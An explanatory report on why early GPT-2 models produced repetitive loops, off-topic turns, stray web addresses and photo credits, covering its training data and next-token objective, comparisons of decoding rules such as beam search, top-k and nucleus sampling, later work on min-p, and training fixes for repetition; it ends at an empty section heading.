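# Repetition, nonsense, stray web addresses and mixed languages in the text of early GPT-2 models

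## How GPT-2 was trained and how it writes

GPT-2 is a family of four language models, programs that continue a piece of text. The San Francisco company OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 and released the models in stages over the next nine months. GPT-2 became famous because the largest model could continue the first lines of a news story in fluent English for a page or more, which was new. But the models often failed in ways that users soon learned to recognise. They repeated a phrase until they reached the length limit, changed the subject mid-paragraph, filled neatly numbered lists with nonsense, added stray web addresses, and occasionally switched to another language.

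These failures look less strange once it is clear what OpenAI trained the models to do, and on what text.

### Predicting the next token

GPT-2 reads and writes text as tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a single byte, the small unit in which computers store characters. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper by Radford, Wu and colleagues that OpenAI published at the launch, describes a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common words have their own tokens, while a rare surname may need three or four.

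GPT-2 is trained only to predict the next token. For any stretch of text, the model gives each of the 50,257 tokens a probability of coming next, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the millions of numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the smallest model's description on the site where most people now download it, the input is a run of 1,024 consecutive tokens, the target is the same run shifted by one token, and a mask keeps later tokens out of each prediction. No person labels the text. Training rewards truth and coherence only so far as they help to predict the next token.

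Radford and colleagues write the probability of a whole text as a product of such predictions. For a text of n tokens, s₁ to sₙ:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The formula is exact for any probabilities over sequences. A program that can predict one token from the tokens before it can therefore score any text that fits in its input, and it can also write one.

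GPT-2 writes one token at a time. It computes probabilities for the token that follows the prompt, and a decoding rule, such as "always take the most likely", picks one. The program adds that token to the end of the text, feeds the lengthened text back into the model, and repeats the process. The model does not outline or revise, so it cannot go back and remove a bad word. The input also does not distinguish the user's words from the model's own, so any clumsy phrase the model produces becomes part of the text it has to continue.

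GPT-2 can process at most 1,024 tokens at once, which is around 750 words of English. Its predecessor, GPT, had a limit of 512 tokens. When a text exceeds GPT-2's limit, the beginning drops out and no longer influences what follows.

### Perplexity

The usual measure of a language model is perplexity, which expresses how surprised the model is by a text. It is the probability of the text, turned upside down and averaged over the tokens:

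perplexity = p(s₁, …, sₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of "The dog barked" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. (A real model would give the first word a much lower probability.) The product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had faced four equally likely tokens at every step. In a text this short, one unlikely token has a large effect. If the last word had a probability of only 1/1,000, the perplexity would rise to 20.

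Researchers often report perplexity per word instead of per token so that they can compare models with different vocabularies. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Radford and colleagues measured a perplexity of 37.50 for their smallest model and 17.48 for their largest. This is a large improvement, but perplexity on human-written text doesn't directly measure what happens when a model continues its own output for several hundred tokens, which is when most of GPT-2's visible failures occur.

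### Starting from nothing

One entry in the vocabulary marks the end of a document instead of representing text. In the training data, it separated each web page from the next, so the token after it could begin any kind of page, such as a match report, a recipe or a forum post.

The model can also write without a prompt. In this mode, called unconditional generation, the program supplies only the marker, and the model produces a document of any kind. OpenAI included a script for this with its first release, along with a folder of unfiltered samples from the largest model, some unconditional and some continuing pages from its test data. The script generates a fixed number of tokens, so if the model produces the marker partway through, the sample continues into a new document, which is usually unrelated to the one before. This switch is correct behaviour, since unrelated pages followed one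 another in the same way during training, but a reader who overlooks the marker will mistake the switch for incoherence.

### Four models, released over nine months

All four models are transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all later language models, and they differ in size. The layer counts and perplexity scores below come from Radford and colleagues. The release months come from *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release.

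| Parameters in the paper | Parameters as restated | Layers | Perplexity on WikiText-103 | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117M | 124M | 12 | 37.50 | February 2019 |
| 345M | 355M | 24 | 26.37 | May 2019 |
| 762M | 774M | 36 | 22.05 | August 2019 |
| 1,542M | 1.5B | 48 | 17.48 | November 2019 |

The models have two sets of reported sizes because OpenAI miscounted their parameters. In May its code repository still listed 117M and 345M; by August OpenAI had changed the figures and added a note that the original counts "were wrong due to an error". The old numbers remain in file names and in papers from 2019, so "117M" and "124M" refer to the same model.

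OpenAI held the larger models back because it feared people would use them for fake news articles, impersonation and spam. During the delay it monitored online forums for signs of abuse, and partner universities studied how convincing the text was. OpenAI reported in November that people in a Cornell University survey rated the credibility of the output at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the 1.5B model. The small increase between the last two made the company more inclined to publish the 1.5B model. It came out on 5 November, the same day as Synced's news report *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

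The name "early GPT-2" can therefore refer to different models. Radford and colleagues reserve "GPT-2" for the largest model, which produced the samples that newspapers reprinted in February 2019. But until May, the public could download only the smallest model, which had about a twelfth of the parameters. People who tried "GPT-2" at home that spring and got rambling, repetitive text were not running the model that produced the newspaper samples. Many of the odd outputs in circulation from those months came from the small model, and it would be unfair to judge the whole family by them, though the larger models had the same faults, as OpenAI reported.

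### The web pages behind it

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a new collection of web text that relied on users of the discussion site Reddit as filters. Radford and colleagues collected every outbound link from a Reddit post that had earned at least 3 karma, the site's score for approval by other users. This was a low bar, since it meant only that a few people had found the link interesting, educational or funny. The researchers passed over the obvious source, a huge public archive of web pages called Common Crawl, because they found, as others had, that much of it was unintelligible, and paying people to filter it would have cost too much.

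That gave 45 million links, none later than December 2017. Two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, then extracted the text. They try to identify the article on a web page and discard menus, photo credits, "read more" lines and other boilerplate. They make mistakes, and any boilerplate they missed went into the training data with nothing to distinguish it from the article text. After removing duplicates and doing some rough cleaning, OpenAI had slightly over 8 million documents, totaling 40 GB of text.

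OpenAI also removed all Wikipedia pages, because many standard tests draw on Wikipedia and a model that had trained on the answers would score too well. It filtered out pages in other languages too. According to Solaiman and colleagues, this filter only removed documents with less than 50% English, so a mostly English page with some French in it could stay.

OpenAI released only a sample of WebText. *OpenGPT-2*, which describes an independent attempt in 2019 to rebuild the largest model, found that the documents in that sample run from 40 to 1,024 tokens, so a text of about thirty words could count as a document. Other researchers used the same method to build a public substitute, OpenWebText. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "openwebtext"* lists its size as 8,013,769 documents and just under 40 GB, very close to the original. OpenWebText is the best available place to look for the source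 of a strange output, but a phrase found there was probably, not certainly, in WebText too.

Radford and colleagues report that all four GPT-2 models, even the largest, underfit WebText, meaning that their predictions on unseen pages were still improving when training stopped.

### Continuing a document, not answering a user

GPT-2 is a base model, which means OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token of web pages. The chat assistants most people know today went through further training to follow instructions and reply to users. GPT-2 had no such training, so it continues a document rather than replying to the user.

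The description on Hugging Face gives five continuations of the prompt "Hello, I'm a language model," by the smallest model. None of them replies to the greeting. One moves on to compilers and how to build "this kind of stuff". Another closes a quotation mark that the prompt never opened, as if the sentence were someone's remark in an article, and starts a new paragraph about the concept of "no-tricks". Both are poor prose, but they are not absurd guesses at how a web page might continue.

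GPT-2's output looks more sensible with a longer prompt. Radford and colleagues gave the smallest and largest models the same passage from a fashion blog, which broke off after describing "Outfit 1", and did not pick the best result. Both models continued with an "Outfit 2" and an "Outfit 3", in paragraphs of roughly the right length and tone. The smaller model's descriptions of the clothes soon stopped making sense (a low neckline, "slightly longer legs"), but it kept the form of the post.

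To get GPT-2 to perform a task, users had to give it a text whose natural continuation was the result they wanted. For a summary, Radford and colleagues put "TL;DR:" after a news article. The abbreviation means "too long; didn't read" and often precedes summaries on the internet. For translation, they listed pairs of English and French sentences joined by equals signs and left the last pair unfinished. Without "TL;DR:", the average score of the summaries, which measures their overlap with human ones, fell from 21.4 to 15.0. Even with it, the summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article, which scored 21.0.

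An open-ended prompt does not specify a task, and it may leave the kind of text unclear. "Once upon a time" narrows the possibilities a little, but a bare headline could come from a newspaper, a forum thread or a page of links. A photo credit is therefore a plausible continuation of a headline. This accounts for some of the failures in this report, but not for a sentence repeated forty times, because web pages very seldom contain such repetition.

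### What OpenAI reported at launch

OpenAI acknowledged several faults in its launch post, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), including repetitive text, "unnatural topic switching" and world modeling failures, such as writing about fires that burn under water. The company wrote that it took a few tries to get a good sample. About half of the samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus or *The Lord of the Rings*, but the model could do badly on technical or obscure subjects.

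The samples in the post were better than that because OpenAI had chosen them by hand. It disclosed this in a footnote, adding that it believed the samples were "not too unrepresentative". But the model gave good results only about half the time even on the easiest subjects, so anyone who read only those samples got too favourable an impression. The 50% figure is also a rough estimate, since the post does not define "reasonable" or give the number of samples used. OpenAI later warned in the code repository that the models' worst-case behaviour was "not well-understood" and that their text was often incoherent in ways a quick read would miss.

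Better evidence came in May 2019, when OpenAI published a dataset of unselected output. For each of the four models, it contains 250,000 samples drawn directly from the model's probabilities and another 250,000 drawn only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step. It also includes 250,000 real WebText documents for comparison. OpenAI wanted to help researchers detect machine-written text, and made a first attempt with a simple classifier that looks only at how often words and pairs of words occur. Guessing would be right half the time. Solaiman and colleagues report that on the unrestricted samples, the classifier was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. On the samples restricted to 40 tokens, it was right 97% and 93% of the time. Restricting the choice of tokens therefore made the same models' text easier to tell from human writing by word counts alone.

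## One news opening continued by different decoding rules

OpenAI's two sets of samples from each model differed only in the decoding rule, which determines how the program picks each token. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared many more rules by having the same model, GPT-2 Large (774M parameters), continue the openings of web pages. One opening came from a news story about an unprecedented number of mostly young whales stranded on Australia's west coast. Depending on the rule, GPT-2 continued it with a sentence that looped, the migration of an animal that doesn't exist, the closure of a pumping station, or a whale story with a stray photo credit in the middle.

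### The rules applied to a small example

Suppose the text so far is "The stranded whales were". The table below gives made-up probabilities for the next token, treating each word as one token, and shows how several decoding rules use them. Six words share 95% of the probability. The other 50,251 tokens in the vocabulary share the remaining 5%, so each has, on average, about a one in a million chance.

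| Next token | Pure sampling (the model's own probabilities) | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 3 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| found | 40% | 100% | 67.1% | 53.3% | 43.5% |
| taken | 20% | 0 | 16.8% | 26.7% | 21.7% |
| seen | 15% | 0 | 9.4% | 20.0% | 16.3% |
| dead | 10% | 0 | 4.2% | 0 | 10.9% |
| young | 7% | 0 | 2.1% | 0 | 7.6% |
| towed | 3% | 0 | 0.4% | 0 | 0 |
| all others together | 5% | 0 | under 0.0001% | 0 | 0 |

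Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Here it writes "found" every time, and the same prompt always leads to the same text.

Taking the most probable token at each step doesn't necessarily give the most probable text. Beam search looks further ahead by keeping the b most probable partial texts (b is the beam width), extending each with every possible token, and again keeping the best b. With a width of 2, it would keep both "found" and "taken". Suppose the most likely word after "found" is "dead", at 30%, and the most likely word after "taken" is "to", at 90%. Then "found dead" has a probability of 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12, while "taken to" has 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18. Beam search therefore ranks "taken to" first, a continuation that greedy decoding would have missed by choosing "found".

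Pure sampling draws each token at random with the probability the model gives it. It writes "found" 40% of the time and something from the tail 5% of the time. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this involves no approximation, because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities. Sampling therefore produces each complete text with exactly the probability the model gives it.

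Temperature, written t, reshapes the distribution before the draw. The model first computes a raw score uᵢ for every token, and the program divides the scores by t before it turns them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

At t = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At t = 0.5 the formula amounts to squaring every probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1, which raises "found" from 40% to 67%. The tail shrinks to almost nothing, but every token remains possible.

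Truncation goes further and removes tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable ones. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced and which most software calls top-p, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In both cases the program then divides each surviving probability by the survivors' total, Z:

p′(i) = p(i) / Z

With k = 3, Z is 0.75. With p = 0.9, the four most likely words total only 0.85, so the nucleus also includes the fifth, "young", and Z is 0.92.

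Top-k and nucleus truncation differ most when the distribution changes shape. After "the United States of", almost all the probability belongs to "America". Top-k with k = 3 would still keep two other tokens, probably bad ones, and rescaling would make them slightly more likely. After "She bought a", hundreds of nouns could follow, and k = 3 would discard nearly all of them. The nucleus shrinks in the first case and grows in the second. Holtzman and colleagues write that it tends to hold between one and a thousand tokens.

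### What happened to the whales

In the original article, the next sentence gives poor nutrition as the cause and cites veterinary researchers. Holtzman and colleagues print one machine continuation for each of six settings, which do not include greedy decoding. Holtzman's doctoral thesis, *Interpretation Errors* (2023), reprints the continuations with the labels.

Beam search with a width of 16 generated the claim that the number of stranded whales had risen by more than 50 per cent in the past year. The claim appears twice in one sentence and twice more in the next, where the words are in a slightly different order. The grammar is faultless, and any one of these clauses could have appeared in a newspaper.

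Top-k sampling with k = 40 and a temperature of 0.7, a common combination at the time, also ended in repetition, but took longer. In the generated text, fishermen found a whale off Bundaberg, on the opposite side of the continent. Experts believed that a fishing vessel had struck it and that it died "after being sucked into the ocean". The text then repeated the first sentence word for word.

The text from pure sampling never repeated itself. In it, a food safety authority warned that Australia's beaches "may be revitalised", and more than 50,000 seabirds, sea mammals and seahorses were swept into the sea by "the Holden CS118 and Adelaide Airport CS300" (Holden was an Australian make of car). The text then described a "major white-bat and umidauda migration". "Umidauda" is not a word, but Holtzman and colleagues guess that it is a species of bird.

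Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 produced a text about fin whales. It opens like real news, with storms and cyclones blamed for the deaths of at least nine whales near the Whitsundays, a group of islands in Queensland. Two lines later the whales are "packed in the belly of one killer whale", which is thrashing in fear.

With top-k sampling at k = 640, the continuation leaves the subject immediately. It begins with the closure of "Pumping Station #3" because of construction damage and gives a long web address on the site of the Australian broadcaster ABC for more information. The address ends in a phrase about the top ten killer-whale catastrophes in history. The next line repeats that phrase as the heading of a numbered list, which begins with an incident from 1986: "Up to 12 orcas struck by lightning". The model took the subject of the list from the address it had just written.

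The nucleus sample, with p = 0.95, is the most readable of the six. In it, whaling stations have caught an unprecedented number of calves in their nets, and pilot whales, now vulnerable because wild populations have declined, are restricted to one breeding site a year. The words "Image copyright Yoon Bo Kim" then appear in the middle of the paragraph, and the story switches to petrels and there being room for only "a few new fowl".

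Six texts are weak evidence, since another draw from the same rule would have given a different story. But the same contrast appeared with OpenAI's best-known prompt, in which scientists discover a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with a width of 32 began with a study in a scientific journal and then kept repeating the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico. Pure sampling turned the unicorns into cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros", who say "Lunch, marge". OpenAI's own unicorn story, which was much better, used top-k sampling.

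Wider beams gave worse results. At a width of 64 or more, both GPT-2 Large and the 1.5B model ended the document immediately after the unicorn prompt. Every extra token multiplies the probability of a text by a number below 1, so a thorough search for the most probable text tends to find a very short one.

### Five thousand continuations per rule

For the measurements, Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 texts with each rule. Each prompt was the first paragraph of a WebText page the model had not seen in training, cut to at most 40 tokens. A text ended when the model produced the end-of-document marker or the text reached 200 tokens.

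They compared the results with human-written text on several measures. Perplexity here measures how unlikely the finished text is under GPT-2 Large's predictions. Repetition is the share of texts that end with a phrase of at least two tokens occurring three or more times in a row. Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences a text shares with other texts produced by the same rule, so a higher value means less variety. HUSE also uses human judgement.

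| Decoding rule | Perplexity | Repetition | Self-BLEU | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% | 0.31 | – |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 73.66% | 0.50 | – |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% | 0.44 | – |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.32 | 0.94 |
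| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.32 | 0.97 |

A perplexity of 1.50 means that the tokens chosen by greedy decoding had a geometric mean probability of about 67%, compared with 8% for human text. People often write words that the model gave a low probability, so a text that avoids them doesn't read like human writing. Almost three-quarters of the greedy texts ended in a loop.

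Holtzman and colleagues argue that a better search would not have found sentences that were both good and highly probable, because GPT-2 already assigned beam search's loops a far higher probability than real articles. They conjecture that this is because people talk to tell each other something and so avoid stating the obvious, while a text in which every word is predictable states only the obvious. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* reaches a similar conclusion through decision theory. Looking for the single most probable text makes sense if only one exact text counts as correct and a near miss is worth nothing, but a story about whales has many acceptable continuations.

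The figure of 28.94% makes beam search look better than it is. Holtzman and colleagues note that the rate falls as the beam gets wider largely because the texts get shorter, which leaves less room for a loop. The definition also misses some long loops, since a sentence of 70 tokens cannot occur three times within 200. Beam search's perplexity, which is as low as greedy decoding's, is better evidence of how dull its texts are.

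Pure sampling has the opposite problem. Its text loops slightly less often than human text but has almost twice the perplexity.

None of these figures measures coherence, so Holtzman and colleagues also collected human judgements. For each sampling rule, 20 annotators judged how typical each of 200 texts seemed. HUSE combines these judgements with the probability that the model gives each text. The score is high when a classifier using only those two values fails to separate human from machine text. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97. The low score of 0.19 for k = 40 shows that a rule can avoid obvious nonsense and still produce text that is too predictable to pass as human.

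Nucleus sampling's small lead over k = 640 deserves some caution, partly because the method's inventors measured it. Truncation gives most tokens a probability of exactly zero, which at first pushed the HUSE scores of both truncating rules close to zero, although people liked the texts. Holtzman and colleagues therefore mixed 10% of the model's original distribution back in when they generated texts for this test, so the annotators didn't judge purely truncated text. On the other measures the two rules are close, and k = 640 matches the human repetition rate exactly. The table is strong evidence against greedy decoding and beam search for open-ended prompts, but weaker evidence for nucleus sampling over a generous top-k.

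### The unreliable tail

Holtzman and colleagues blame the incoherence of pure sampling on what they call the unreliable tail: tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together come up too often. The arithmetic is simple. In the small example, the tail had 5% of the probability. Say that a fifth of this belongs to tokens that would make no sense in the sentence. Each step then has a 1% chance of an unsuitable token. If the chance stays the same throughout, a text of 200 tokens contains at least one with a probability of

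1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Half of all texts would contain at least one by the 69th token. If the chance per step were only 0.1%, 18% of the texts would still contain one.

GPT-2 can't delete the bad token and has to continue from it. For example, "Umidauda" isn't a real word and has no token of its own, so the model must have assembled it from smaller pieces. After an unlucky first piece or two, there may have been no real word that could complete them. The sentence then continues normally and puts the size of the migration at an estimated 50,000. Holtzman and colleagues describe the model as "confusing itself" because unlikely tokens create a context unlike those in its training data, which makes its next predictions worse and raises perplexity to 22.73.

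*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) complicates this account. It measures the share of tokens in human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles that each rule would exclude, averaged over five open models, including the largest GPT-2. Top-k sampling excludes 18.1% of the human tokens at k = 10 and 8.1% at k = 50, while nucleus sampling excludes 8.0% at p = 0.9 and 3.9% at p = 0.95. The share of human tokens a rule excludes is always close to the total probability the models give to the tokens it excludes, which means that people use improbable words about as often as the models predict.

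That is hard to reconcile with a tail that has too much probability overall. More likely, the models are about right on how often a rare word will come but poor at picking the one that fits. Where a journalist would choose a rare word to suit the story, pure sampling picks one of thousands more or less at random. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that a match between two totals doesn't show that the individual probabilities are right. They also measured the match on human prose, and text produced by pure sampling soon stops resembling human prose.

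They also found that truncation disproportionately removes content words, the nouns and verbs that carry the information. A classifier that used only a text's predictability and variety could distinguish machine from human writing with an average score near 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. This would explain why OpenAI's samples became easier to detect when the choice was limited to 40 tokens.

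### What truncation doesn't cure

Truncation excludes tokens in the low-probability tail, but not bad tokens to which the model assigns high probability. In the nucleus sample, every token came from the top 95% or so of the probability, including the one that began "Image copyright". WebText contained leftover boilerplate, so a photo credit in the middle of a news story was a reasonable prediction. Truncation also didn't exclude the petrels, because each word follows plausibly from the few before it and no decoding rule in the table checks whether a paragraph is still about whales. It is less clear whether the pumping station was a likely continuation, because k = 640 allows some very poor candidates whenever only a few tokens make sense.

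Truncation doesn't prevent loops either, and too much of it causes them. As k, p or the temperature falls, sampling becomes more like greedy decoding, and Holtzman and colleagues found that every sampling rule loops when its setting is too low. Adding a temperature of 0.7 to top-k with k = 40 raised the repetition rate from 0.78% to 8.86%. Repetition also depends on the text being continued. On a diary page headed "So what's new in my life?", only pure and nucleus sampling avoided repetition, while the other rules produced text full of repeated lines, such as "Happy birthday to me!" printed twice. Once a loop has started, each round makes the next one more likely (see the next section).

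GPT-2 users therefore had to choose a setting that balanced two kinds of failure. For the large model, p = 0.95 was a good compromise, but it excluded some words that people use and still allowed the boilerplate.

### Decoding in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since proposed many other cutoffs. The best known is min-p sampling, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Turning Up the Heat*, designed to stay coherent at high temperatures. It keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's:

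p(i) ≥ p_base × p_max

With a fraction of 0.05, the threshold in the whale example is 0.05 × 40% = 2%, and all six words pass. If the top token had a probability of 95%, the threshold would rise to 4.75%, and hardly any other token could pass. Like nucleus sampling, the rule is stricter when the model is more confident, but it compares each token's probability with the top token's instead of adding probabilities up.

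Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p beat the older rules on both quality and diversity, and their paper was among the top-rated submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) found serious problems with the evidence. In their human study, Nguyen and colleagues had also collected ratings for plain sampling with no cutoff, but they left these ratings, a third of all the scores, out of the paper without disclosing it. Schaeffer and colleagues split the full set of ratings into twelve comparisons, covering quality and diversity at three temperatures against two rival rules. After they corrected for the number of tests, min-p beat its rival in only one comparison, on quality against plain sampling at a temperature of 3.

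They then ran nine models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which took about 6,000 hours on A100 processors. When each rule had the same number of settings to choose from, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others, though with a different prompt format it scored higher for 2 of 12 models. Nguyen and colleagues responded with a new human study, but min-p's advantage again appeared in conditions where the texts scored worse than at lower temperatures or other settings.

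The only comparison that held up was at a temperature of 3, where min-p should win because unlikely tokens hold a very large share of the probability and plain sampling produces incoherent text. Min-p therefore probably does protect text at extreme temperatures, but a user who wants good prose has little reason to use them, and the evidence doesn't show that min-p produces better text than nucleus sampling at ordinary temperatures.

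Researchers keep proposing new rules with similar claims. *Top-H Decoding*, from 2025, reports gains of up to 25.63% over min-p on creative-writing benchmarks. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, show why such claims are hard to check. They count roughly a dozen rules in use, nearly all of which sort the tokens by probability and cut the list at some point. At any step, the longer of two such shortlists therefore contains every token in the shorter one.

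This let Khanbayov and Kurban run two rules so that both wrote the same text until a draw fell between the two cutoffs. With min-p at 0.05 and nucleus sampling at 0.95, a small model's two texts diverged within 256 tokens on 73% of 200 GSM8K problems and within 1,024 tokens on 93.5%. But accuracy differed by at most 2.4 percentage points in the eight pairs of rules where they measured it. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, they estimate that detecting a one-point difference would take about 210 attempts per problem. An odd word in the middle of a calculation may do no harm, so these results are weak evidence about open-ended prose.

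The type of cutoff seems to affect how many human word choices are excluded. Epsilon sampling keeps every token above a fixed probability, however many there are. In tests by Garcés Arias and colleagues, one epsilon setting excluded 4.2% of the tokens human writers used, while nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 excluded 8.8%, though both kept about the same number of candidate tokens on average.

Many users can no longer choose their own decoding settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request changes temperature, top-p or top-k from the default, and requests that set them can also fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, which came out in October. In 2025 Anthropic still let users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 set temperature or top-p, but not both. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and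 warns that lower values may cause looping, particularly on complex mathematical or reasoning tasks.

People who run open models choose their own settings, and the advice they get would have been familiar to Holtzman and colleagues. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind a widely used family of open models, recommends a temperature of 0.6, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 20 for Qwen3 when the model reasons before it answers, with min-p switched off. It tells users in capital letters not to use greedy decoding, which can cause "endless repetitions". The recommended settings for the newer Qwen3.6 include a temperature of 1.0 with a presence penalty of 1.5, according to the model's description as quoted by PhilippeEiffel in *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*. A presence penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared in the text. The Qwen3 description, in a copy hosted by AlphaNeural,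 suggests a value between 0 and 2 against endless repetition, but warns that a higher value may occasionally make the model mix languages.

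## Why repetition feeds itself

Holtzman and colleagues also found that each repetition of a phrase made the next one more likely, so a loop gets harder to leave the longer it runs. The effect held for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, whatever their length, and was similar for random phrases and phrases from human text.

A small rise in the probability of each token can greatly prolong repetition. Suppose, for illustration, that a phrase has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9. The whole phrase then has a probability of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so under pure sampling another copy follows about one time in three. If the earlier copies raise each token's probability to 0.99, the whole phrase has a probability of 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. Even if the probability rose no further, nine or ten more copies would follow on average before the repetition ended. At 0.999 per token, the average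 would be about a hundred.

Most decoding rules make it even harder to escape the loop. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it can't leave while each repeated token has a probability of 0.9. A temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of repeating the whole phrase from 0.35 to at least 0.88. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 behaves exactly like greedy decoding once every token in the phrase reaches a probability of 0.95, because the nucleus then contains only the repeated token at each step.

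### Repeating a sentence on purpose

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, studied the effect in a transformer about the size of GPT-2 Large, trained on the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-103. Given a passage about a lunar crater, the model, using greedy decoding, soon generated "the South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" and repeated it until the text ended. In the human-written articles, only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

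For the main experiment, the researchers took 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random words. They copied each one 100 times in a row and recorded the probability the model gave every token in every copy. More than 90% of the tokens became more probable after one earlier copy. For example, "oranges" is more likely after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. With more copies, the probabilities rose almost without interruption until they levelled off. The effect appeared even with a string nobody had written before, which began "fría backed rounds Manganiello Benzedrine".

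Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. It was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with, and the probabilities of those sentences rose faster and levelled off at a high value after a few copies. Greedy decoding produces this kind of sentence, so its text is the most likely to loop, and it cannot leave a loop once one starts. Sampling helps because it produces less predictable sentences and sometimes draws a token that differs from the earlier copy.

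The measurement is also evidence against an older theory, which treated a language model as if it predicted each word from only the one before it and attributed loops to words that many other words lead to. The number of earlier copies could not affect such a model's predictions. But self-reinforcement mainly explains why a loop continues. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain why the model learned to behave this way.

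### The training objective

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed the training objective for repetition. They trained a transformer with the standard objective and had it continue human-written openings using greedy decoding. On average, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

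"Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training" argues that ordinary training has two flaws. It adjusts the probabilities of all tokens with little emphasis on which one ranks first, although greedy decoding uses only that token. It also trains the model only to predict the next token of human text, not to continue its own, so small errors can build up when the model writes alone.

Even when the model was given human text, its top predictions repeated recent words more often than the text did. The top prediction was one of the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, whereas the actual next word was one of them 49% of the time. This doesn't prove that the model's probabilities were wrong. If "the" has a 40% chance of coming next and a hundred rarer words share the rest, a model with correct probabilities will always have "the" as its top prediction, even though "the" comes next only 40% of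 the time.

The remedy that Welleck and colleagues proposed, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty for words that have already occurred. The loss at each step, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −log p(correct token) − α × Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum runs over every earlier token c except the correct next one, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 1 and natural logarithms, an earlier token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds 0.11. In a second version, the model continues an opening, and training lowers the probability of each token in its continuation that belongs to a repeated sequence. Fewer than 1,500 updates of this kind reduced repetition substantially. Welleck and colleagues report that human judges preferred text produced by beam search from the retrained model to text produced by nucleus sampling from the ordinary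 one.

Xu and colleagues compared both versions with their own method, called DITTO. It trains the model on artificial documents in which one sentence repeats until the input is full, and it penalises any departure from a steady decline:

loss = −log(1 − |pₙ − λ × pₙ₋₁|)

Here pₙ is the probability of a token in the nth copy of the sentence. With λ = 0.5, the loss is zero when the token is half as probable in each copy as in the one before, so a probability of 0.8 should fall to 0.4 and then to 0.2. All the results below use greedy decoding to generate 100 words after a 50-word opening.

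| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Repeated sentences | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.68 |
| Unlikelihood, earlier words only | 28.3% | 7.4% | 26.98 |
| Unlikelihood, both versions | 7.6% | 0.05% | 25.95 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 24.33 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – |

The model trained with the combined version of unlikelihood training repeated itself least, but Xu and colleagues found that its text usually had little to do with the opening. In a comparison run by DITTO's inventors, human judges preferred DITTO's text in 65% of the pairs. When the researchers fed repeated sentences to the models, the sentences' probabilities still rose with every copy under unlikelihood training, but fell under DITTO. Unlikelihood training had made loops rarer without removing self-reinforcement.

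This is weak evidence that the ordinary objective causes loops, because a penalty on repetition should reduce repetition whatever its cause. The decoding rule also made more difference than any of the new objectives. With top-k sampling at k = 50, 1.6% of the ordinary model's four-word sequences were repeats, close to the human figure.

### Repetition in the training text

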